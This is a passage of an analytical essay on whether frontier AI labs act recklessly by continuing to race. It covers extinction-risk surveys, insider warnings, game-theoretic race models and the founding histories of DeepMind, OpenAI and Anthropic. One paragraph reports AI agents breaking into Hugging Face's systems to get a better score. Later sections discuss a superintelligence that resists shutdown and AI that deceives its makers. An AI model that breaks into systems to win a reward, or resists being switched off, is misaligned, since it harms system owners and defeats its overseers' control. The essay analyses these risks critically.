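Interest in AI safety has also grown within China. Officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and a government framework published in September lists loss of control among the risks. Zhipu slightly delayed the release of its GLM 5.3 model by reviewing its security first and then releasing the weights in stages. Yet the state newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. His support for export controls makes that charge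 easier to believe.

None of these talks limited how fast either country's labs may go. A channel for reporting incidents is useful once something has gone wrong, but it doesn't let either government see how far the other's labs have progressed, which both would need to know before they could slow down together.

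## Whether going on is reckless: the argument premise by premise

Several labs held back training or releases in 2026 because they saw dangers in their own models, but none left the race. Under the *Model Penal Code*, staying in the race is reckless if the risk is substantial, the people in charge know about it and nothing justifies taking it.

### How large researchers think the risk is

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the answers predate that summer's accidents. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses for people who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses went into the analysis.

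One question asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (wording from the 2023 edition, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. These estimates include outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future.

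Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to. Researchers at frontier labs are probably under-represented because the labs now publish less. Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the median audience member put a similar risk at 40 to 60%.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024, asking them to say in their own words what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named problems of alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts hides researchers' uncertainty by treating them as able to predict the future.

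The two surveys don't contradict each other, because someone can think extinction has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about fake news, which already exists. In the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. If the two samples held the same views, at least 38% of researchers would have to believe this and also see a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Many researchers seem to think the risk is substantial but worth taking. AI Impacts' respondents were also evenly split on speed, with 34% saying faster development would make them most optimistic about the next five years and 34% saying slower development would.

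Cybernews ran a more recent but much smaller poll in October 2026, asking 103 researchers about AI that improves itself. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible.

### What insiders say

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. IBTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that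 Hubinger also said current models are no extinction threat, and that Anthropic is doing its best but does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Others gave similar or higher figures. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he finds absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about half. Both were interviewed for a series by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

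Coxon left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he was worried about what the company would do as the pressure grew. So his resignation is good evidence of what people at the labs fear, but it does little to show that competition has already made Anthropic less careful.

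Insiders have seen unreleased models. They are also a selected group, because people who expect AI to have little effect are less likely to take a job at a frontier lab or join its safety team.

### Researchers who think the danger is small or ill-defined

Yann LeCun, the first head of Meta's AI research, has long dismissed the fear of extinction. He argues that language models understand too little of the physical world to become as intelligent as people, and that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. The Hugging Face break-in weakens his second argument, because the agents didn't need a wish to dominate anyone to break in. They acted as if they wanted a better score. Still, breaking into a company's computers is very far from causing human extinction.

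Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, separates the risk of AI from the risk of AGI. In his view, even a stupid system could do great harm if it were unreliable and people gave it control of something important, so a lab can be reckless without being anywhere near AGI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a model's abilities in a test differ from its power in the world. They say people take decades to adopt a powerful technology, and can meanwhile add monitoring, limits on access and ways to shut it down. This argument is strongest for hospitals and banks, which change slowly, and weaker for the labs, which can immediately use a new model to help build the next one.

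Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the percentages. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and engineers can calculate the chance that a bridge fails from the strength of its steel. There are no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so any figure is a guess. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports an objection from Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, that the predictions resemble religious arguments because nobody can prove them wrong.

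### What such probabilities are worth

The answers depend on the wording. AI Impacts got a median date of 2042 when it asked when machines would outperform people at every task, but 2098 when it asked when every occupation could be automated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap was more than 69 years in the survey's 2023 edition. People whose views about when AGI will arrive are this unstable probably don't have precise views about what it will do.

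Skill at forecasting doesn't settle how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. The superforecasters earned their records on questions about elections and economies, which resolve within a few years and, unlike extinction, leave people alive to check the answer.

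Recklessness in law does not require a measured frequency of harm. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend can't say how likely a lorry is to be coming, but no court would acquit him on the ground that the risk hadn't been measured. The test is whether every plausible estimate of the risk is low enough to ignore.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that an industry should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Hubinger's figure works out at about 1% a year, or 100 times that limit. The superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly half the limit, but a limit meant for accidents that kill a few people is surely too lenient for one that kills everyone. The risk is therefore substantial whether the true figure is 5% or 25%. Anyone who denies this has to be confident that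 the chance is below about 1 in 1,000 per decade, and it is hard to see where LeCun or anyone else could get that confidence.

A lab could also be reckless about disasters well short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 about catastrophes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts estimated that 18 of 24 types of risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. With practical precautions, only five stayed above 10%. The financial threshold is low, though, since a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion.

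### What the labs' leaders know

Leaders of the top three labs signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports. In January 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has put the chance of annihilation at up to 20%. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic joined Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in writing *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper on what might follow if AI took over their companies' work.

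If these statements were marketing, as some critics believe, the leaders would be dishonest but not reckless, because they would not believe in the risk. Coxon denies that they are marketing and says executives express more fear in private than to the press. Samuel Marks, who works on overseeing AI at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause extinction, according to LBC's *They're gambling with our lives*.

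Awareness varies between companies. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had. Neither Mark Zuckerberg nor Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek signed the 2023 statement, so the charge against their companies might have to be negligence rather than recklessness.

The labs have a better answer than ignorance. Hubinger and Coxon agree that present models cannot wipe out humanity, so a lab that trains one more model today may be taking almost none of the 10% risk. The lab can say it will stop before its models become that dangerous. To do so, it would have to recognise when it was near that point and be willing to stop while rivals continued. Several labs have already made their promises to pause depend on what competitors do.

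### The defence that somebody worse would win

The labs' most common justification is that if they left, somebody more careless would build AGI. Whether this works depends on how their presence affects the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless lab wins and 15% if a careful one does. If a careful lab joins and has a 30% chance of winning, the average risk falls from 20% to 18.5%. But an extra competitor also makes everyone hurry. If that adds 2 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the average rises to 20.5%, and the world would have been safer if the careful lab had stayed out.

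| What happens | Total risk |
|---|---|
| The careful lab stays out | 20% |
| It joins and nobody speeds up | 18.5% |
| It joins and everyone's speed adds 2 points | 20.5% |
| The same, but its rivals copy precautions worth 1 point | 19.8% |
| It adds 2 points, nobody copies it and its own AI carries an 18% risk | 21.4% |

The lab is 5 points safer than its rivals and has a 30% chance of winning, so joining lowers the overall risk only if its entry makes the race less than 1.5 points more dangerous. Dario Amodei's "race to the top" is a bet that rivals will copy the lab's safety practices, as they do in the fourth row. The last row shows what happens if the lab overestimates how much safer it is, as any lab might. The Future of Life Institute's graders gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, so the safety gap between labs may be small where it matters most.

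Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and they add up differently for a lab that is already in the race. Leaving would not undo the hurry the lab has already caused, and its staff might take what they know to a rival. So staying could be the right choice even for a lab that should not have joined.

Sometimes "worse" means authoritarian instead of careless. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, lay out what each of two countries would get according to people who want to race:

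| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better for each side whatever the rival does, although both would prefer to hold back together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this picture leaves out too much of the danger. Even AI that obeys its owners could help a small group seize power, provoke a nuclear-armed rival into attacking first, or disrupt society faster than it can adapt. Laws and treaties take time, and a race shortens the time available. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore cut the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race.

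That change alone doesn't alter the choice, because 1 still beats 0. They also argue that winning is worth less than 4. Being one step ahead may not be enough to dominate a rival that has nearly the same AI, and a state that fears domination could sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its model. They say AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can resist the most capable governments. If racing alone were worth 2.5, a country should hold back whenever it thinks the odds are better than two in three that its rival will too. They add that a country can influence those odds, since its own racing gives the rival a reason to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall, argues that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

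A supporter of racing can reply that if small leads bring little power, the AI itself may also be less dangerous than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose. Their argument is also hard to apply to companies, because a government can negotiate a treaty or threaten to retaliate, while antitrust law limits what a lab can agree with its competitors. They admit they are unsure what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, and the labs say their own rivals are certain to race.

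### The claim that nobody can win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can't choose what the AI they train ends up wanting. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to eat food that kept them alive, yet people invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence whose goals differed slightly from the intended ones would want resources that humans need and would stop anyone from switching it off. Developers would get no second attempt, because a failure would kill the people who might learn from it.

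If they are right, the defence of the careful lab fails. With risks of 99% and 98% instead of the example's 20% and 15%, a careful lab that wins three times in ten would reduce the overall risk by only 0.3 percentage points. Who wins would hardly matter, and the only safe course would be for nobody to build AGI.

Critics dispute several steps of the argument. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that making a working pathogen is like building a Lego model without instructions, in which one misplaced piece ruins everything. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that a clever AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Even with that person's help, the experiment could still fail in many ways.

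The claim that developers get only one attempt seems the weakest part. It would be plausible if AI became superhuman overnight, but if AI improves by steps, weaker systems will fail first and people can learn from those failures, as they did from the break-ins of 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a lesson from a system too weak to deceive its makers may not hold for a stronger one. This is a serious reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that extinction is nearly certain. The case against racing doesn't require near-certainty, since a person who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a halt is feasible has enough reason to want one.

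### What delay costs

Labs also say that AGI would cure diseases and make people rich, so every year of delay harms people. The economist Charles Jones, in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asks how much risk economic growth from AI could justify. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. People choose how long to run the AI before switching it off for good.

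How much risk people should accept depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the last, they should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a risk of just over 4%. Jones finds that they should accept much more risk if AI also prolongs life, because extra years don't lose their value in the way extra money does.

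In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom weighs the risk of building superintelligence against the longer lives it could bring. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive is going to die anyway. If people can expect about 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 if it is built and they survive, which is roughly how long they would live if they never aged past young adulthood, then building it would increase the average person's expected years of life even at a 97% risk of immediate death, compared with never building it.

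The labs, however, are choosing between building superintelligence sooner and building it later. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the 8.3 billion alive. Even if safe superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, twelve months of delay under a common rule lowered the risk from 75% to 47%. Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. His argument is a reason not to impose a permanent ban, but it does little to justify a lab shortening its tests by a month.

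He also counts only people who already exist. In 2003, he included future generations and calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Averaging also obscures who takes the risk. An 80-year-old with cancer might sensibly accept odds that would be unreasonable for her healthy granddaughter, who can wait ten years for a safer operation.

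### Whether leaving would change anything

Geoffrey Irving says the companies racing to build AGI could simply stop. A lab may say that its own exit would change nothing because the others would carry on, but he thinks companies overestimate how far this is purely a coordination problem.

In Armstrong and colleagues' game, the effect of a team leaving the race depends on which team it is. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.4, so its safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the weakest team leaves, the risk stays the same. If the second team leaves, the leader is ahead by 0.5 and can be completely safe. But if the leader leaves, the remaining two are only 0.1 apart, so safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

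So the excuse is true for a lab that is far behind but false for the lab in second place, whose exit would do the most good. The leading lab can offer a stronger excuse. Because the lead changes so often, OpenAI and Anthropic could each claim to be the leader when it suited them.

Small effects also matter when so many lives are at stake. Lowering the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 830,000 lives on average. So "it would change almost nothing" is a much worse excuse for a lab than for someone deciding whether to turn off a light.

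Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not think his work directly reduced the danger. That is a reasonable defence for a safety researcher, but it doesn't necessarily apply to his employer, which may use his work to release models sooner.

### The people who did not agree to it

A patient can refuse a risky operation, but the public has no similar way to refuse the race to build AGI. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful, but using a chatbot to write an email is not consent to superintelligence. Still, it is unclear how seriously respondents meant their answers about extinction, since few of them behave as if they expect it.

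Most of the national security experts surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, supported the survey.

No technology could go ahead if everyone had to consent to it. Drivers, power stations and airlines all endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and we accept this because elected governments set the limits and courts compensate the injured. But nobody could compensate the victims of extinction, and no American law yet limits how fast a lab may advance. A slowdown would also affect people without their consent, including those who die waiting for a cure. That is a good reason for legislatures to make the decision rather than the companies that profit.

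### Blame for the race as a whole

Each lab might pass the test even if the race as a whole fails it. Suppose four labs are racing and the chance of catastrophe is 18%, but it would rise to 19% if any one lab quit and fall to zero if all four did. Each lab could then truthfully say that quitting on its own would raise the risk, but together they are running an 18% risk that they could avoid by all quitting.

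Courts have faced a small version of this problem. In *State v. McFadden* (1982), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld McFadden's manslaughter convictions for two deaths in a street race. His opponent had lost control and hit an oncoming car, killing himself and a child. McFadden's car hit nobody, but the court held him responsible because he had taken part in the race that caused the deaths. However, either driver could have ended that race by slowing down, whereas no single lab can end the AGI race that way.

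When a lab cannot end the race alone, it is fairer to judge the lab by what it does to help end the race. A lab that believed only competition kept it going would promise publicly to stop if the others did, let outsiders check that it had, and support a law that bound every lab, including itself. Amodei's call for legal limits on the speed of AI development partly meets this standard. OpenAI reportedly lobbied against mandatory audits, which may count against it. A lab cannot use competition as an excuse if it works to defeat the rule that would restrain its competitors.

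Governments share the blame, because only they can bind every lab and they have had the same warnings as the labs. Donald Trump refused to back a slowdown within days of the labs' leaders asking for one. A lab that had honestly asked for a common rule and been refused would be less to blame for staying in the race, but it would still have to take whatever precautions it could manage on its own.

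## How DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded

Before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman was already arguing that somebody worse would otherwise win the race to build AI. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message, which became an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit tried in April and May 2026.

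Emails and private notes from the time, made public through that lawsuit, show how OpenAI was founded. For DeepMind and Anthropic, most of the evidence is what people told journalists years later, when the founders had rivals and reputations to consider.

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Shane Legg had a link to the rationalists before he co-founded DeepMind. He wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2008 the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) gave him a $10,000 prize for his research. He met his co-founder Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, at University College London, where both were studying the brain. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's family who had helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims.

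In August 2010 Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, the institute's annual conference. The programme lists a talk by Hassabis on using neuroscience to build AGI and one by Legg on measuring intelligence. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had helped start the conference and was one of the institute's main donors.

What happened next is known only from recollections. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Thiel at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. Hassabis said he had prepared for the meeting for a year. He knew Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the game instead of asking for money. Thiel invited them back, and his firm became DeepMind's first major investor.

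Legg was already a founder of DeepMind, which meant to build human-level AI, when he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview on LessWrong. Asked how likely human extinction was within a year of human-level AI, he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

The weak version of the origins claim is therefore true of DeepMind. A rationalist institute awarded one founder a prize and hosted talks by two of them, and the institute's founder apparently introduced the DeepMind founders to their investor. But the institute does not seem to have given Hassabis the idea, since he has said he wanted to build AI from his teens. The founders also did not start DeepMind because they distrusted another lab, since hardly any other lab had the same goal.

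### How the fear of Google produced OpenAI

Distrust became a factor when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Musk was already an investor in DeepMind. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, he tried to buy the company to keep it away from Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Musk has often said that Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about future machines. Isaacson dates their quarrel to Musk's birthday party in 2013, while the New York Times dates it to his party in 2015. The quarrel could explain Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind only if the earlier date is right.

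Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Bostrom, a co-author of the 2013 race model, argued that a machine much cleverer than people might harm them by pursuing a badly chosen goal. That August, Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote two blog posts about superhuman AI in early 2015. He called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and praised Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI. He published those thanks months before OpenAI existed, so they are better evidence of the movements' influence on him than anything he or his critics have said since.

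The Future of Life Institute had meanwhile brought many of the future competitors together in January 2015, at a conference in Puerto Rico on keeping AI beneficial. The group photograph includes Musk, all three DeepMind founders, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google. The caption does not name Altman. In an open letter, the participants called for more safety research but did not propose a new lab. The conference can therefore explain how some of the people met, but not where the plan for one came from.

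In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world, and that the researchers receive compensation like that at a start-up if the project worked. Physicists had joined the original Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, and nearly all of them kept working after Germany was out of the race to build one.

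In June Altman added details, quoted in PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. The mission would be to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and a board of five would decide on its use in unclear cases. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder. Musk replied, "Agree on all," but Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz never took those seats.

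In these emails, Altman was pitching to Musk, a rich man who already feared Google. They are good evidence of which argument Altman expected to work on him, but weaker evidence of what Altman believed. Altman had expressed much the same fear in blog posts a few months earlier, which makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote to Musk.

That summer Altman and Musk had dinner near Stanford with Greg Brockman, who had just left the payments company Stripe, and several researchers, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei. They discussed whether it was too late to start a lab that could compete with Google's. Sutskever and Brockman became founders of OpenAI. Amodei went to Google, then joined OpenAI in 2016.

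OpenAI's incorporation papers from December 2015 state that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". Musk's draft of the mission statement described the lab as working "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns", and Altman added a line about spreading the technology as widely as possible.

The founders privately qualified this last promise within a month. An article on the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex had argued that publishing everything could help a careless developer build dangerous AI. Sutskever read it and wrote to the others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and Fortune (2024) reports that Musk replied "Yup."

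### The same fear inside OpenAI

Musk kept worrying about DeepMind. In 2016 he wrote, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Within two years his co-founders were saying similar things about him.

The quarrel began over money. In February 2016 Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to the index of exhibits in The Tech Emails Files. In 2017 an OpenAI system beat a top professional at the video game Dota 2. Altman testified that immediately after the win, Musk said they needed to get "way more capital". Sutskever told the jury that the match started the discussion of a for-profit company, because progress needed "a big computer". *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports both statements. Both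 men testified under oath, but almost nine years after the event, and each had an interest in the outcome. The emails support them on this point.

The founders could not agree on who would control the new company. On 15 September 2017 Musk registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Technologies as OpenAI's proposed successor. OpenAI says he wanted majority equity and full control. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, told him that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI.

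On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told him the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They reminded Musk of his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued against building a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why he wanted so much to be chief executive and whether he had political goals. Musk replied that this was the final straw. He said the others could start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they committed themselves.

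Brockman's private notes contain a less lofty motive. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote in September 2017, according to Fortune (2026); PC Gamer dates what appears to be the same note to August. He thought that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both the group's ability to choose and "the economics". On 6 November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to it: "If three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." (A b-corp, as he used the word, was a for-profit company with a social purpose.)

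These notes are probably the most candid of the exhibits, because Brockman had no reader to persuade. But people write things in a diary that they no longer believe a week later. The notes do rule out the explanation that the founders turned to profit only because they could find no other way to pay for computers. Fear of a dictator, the cost of research and the prospect of a fortune all pushed Brockman in the same direction, and nobody can now say which would have been enough on its own.

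Musk then proposed folding OpenAI into his car company Tesla, which he called "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". The others refused, and he left the board in 2018. Later that year he told them that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 and took investment from Microsoft. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that OpenAI wanted giant data centres and that most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of its claims. O'Brien adds that Microsoft also wanted a way to compete with Google in AI research. Altman later texted Musk that the founders "saw no alternative", given the capital they needed.

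This sequence is some of the best evidence from the labs' early history for the incentive claim. A group that had promised to ignore financial returns concluded within two years that it could not keep up with Google on donations. But it gave up a legal structure, which is different from giving up safety tests, and the founders could have chosen to do research on a smaller scale and let Google stay ahead.

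### What the court left undecided

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, after he had founded a competing lab. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity". According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI answered that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever and that Musk was suing because he had not got control. In an earlier motion, OpenAI (2025) had also argued that no charitable trust existed for him to enforce.

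On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had filed his claims too late. Their finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, whether Microsoft had helped it to do so. Both men's supporters have nonetheless presented the verdict as a judgement on OpenAI's honesty, or as a refusal to make one.

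Musk legally had three years to sue over a charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. Given when he sued, the harm had to have occurred after August 2021 for the first claim and after August 2022 for the second, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he had understood what was happening only in 2023, but that was hard to believe because he had tweeted in 2020 that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI.

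Rich Stanton, who read the exhibits for PC Gamer, thinks Musk was right that the others misled him. Brockman's notes from November 2017 support this. Musk's position is weaker as a defence of the nonprofit, because two months earlier he had registered a for-profit company for OpenAI, which he wanted to run. He seems to have objected mainly to someone else controlling a for-profit OpenAI.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He could not appeal immediately in the ordinary way, because the judge had split the case into phases and had not yet dealt with his antitrust claims. On 19 May he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), written after 10 August, found that she had not entered one and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. At the end of November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo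 el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. Some headlines about an appeal to the Ninth Circuit refer to a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

The judge also appointed a mediator in July, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports. If mediation leads to a settlement, a court might never rule on whether OpenAI kept its founding promise.

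### Why Anthropic's founders left

OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure in December 2020. It said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research", and that it supported the move. The prediction about product development turned out to be badly wrong. The announcement is almost the only public record from the time, and it contains no hint of a quarrel. But departing employees and their employers usually agree on polite wording, so it is weak evidence about why they left.

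Later accounts are much harsher. Karen Hao (2025), in *Empire of AI*, writes that Amodei and his colleagues took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation far more seriously than Altman did. They objected to his lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and to what they saw as a habit of telling people whatever would win their agreement. Because they expected Altman to control the most dangerous technology in history, they thought dishonesty on his part could endanger everyone.

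The New York Times reported in December 2023 that Anthropic's founders had tried to get Altman removed before they left OpenAI. Anthropic denied this and said the founders had decided to leave and negotiated their exit.

Amodei has stressed different reasons for leaving OpenAI at different times. In 2023 he told Fortune that his group there believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that they also needed work on safety. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the group had not left over the Microsoft deal. He said that arguing with somebody else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people you trusted. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders had to be trustworthy, and that anyone who worked for a dishonest leader was contributing to something bad.

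As the two companies became close rivals, his public reasons for leaving shifted from research strategy towards the character of his former boss. He may have felt freer to be frank after some years, and may also have come to remember the split in a way that suited the rivalry. His emails from 2020 could settle the question, as the exhibits did for some of OpenAI's story, but no lawsuit has yet forced anyone to publish them.

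Amodei's denial about Microsoft is compatible with Hao's account, because he could have accepted the deal and still resented how his boss arranged it. The group did not leave because it wanted AI to advance more slowly. Amodei had led the work on GPT-3, the model that convinced much of the industry that larger models were worth paying for. Hao says he wanted to speed up development while holding back use. She adds that several techniques behind OpenAI's commercial success, including training models on people's ratings of their answers, had started as safety projects.

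### How far the founders were effective altruists

Dario Amodei was close to effective altruism well before Anthropic was founded in 2021. He was an early signer of the Giving What We Can pledge, whose members promise at least 10% of their income to effective charities. In a 2017 write-up about OpenAI, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as its head, Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Hao writes that many people on OpenAI's safety side had been early adherents of effective altruism.

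Anthropic's launch announcement in May 2021 described a company working on reliable and steerable AI, and did not mention effective altruism. Association with the movement became embarrassing after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous donor and later went to prison for fraud. According to Hao, many people in the technology industry quickly stopped calling themselves effective altruists but kept the movement's values and vocabulary, and their friends in it.

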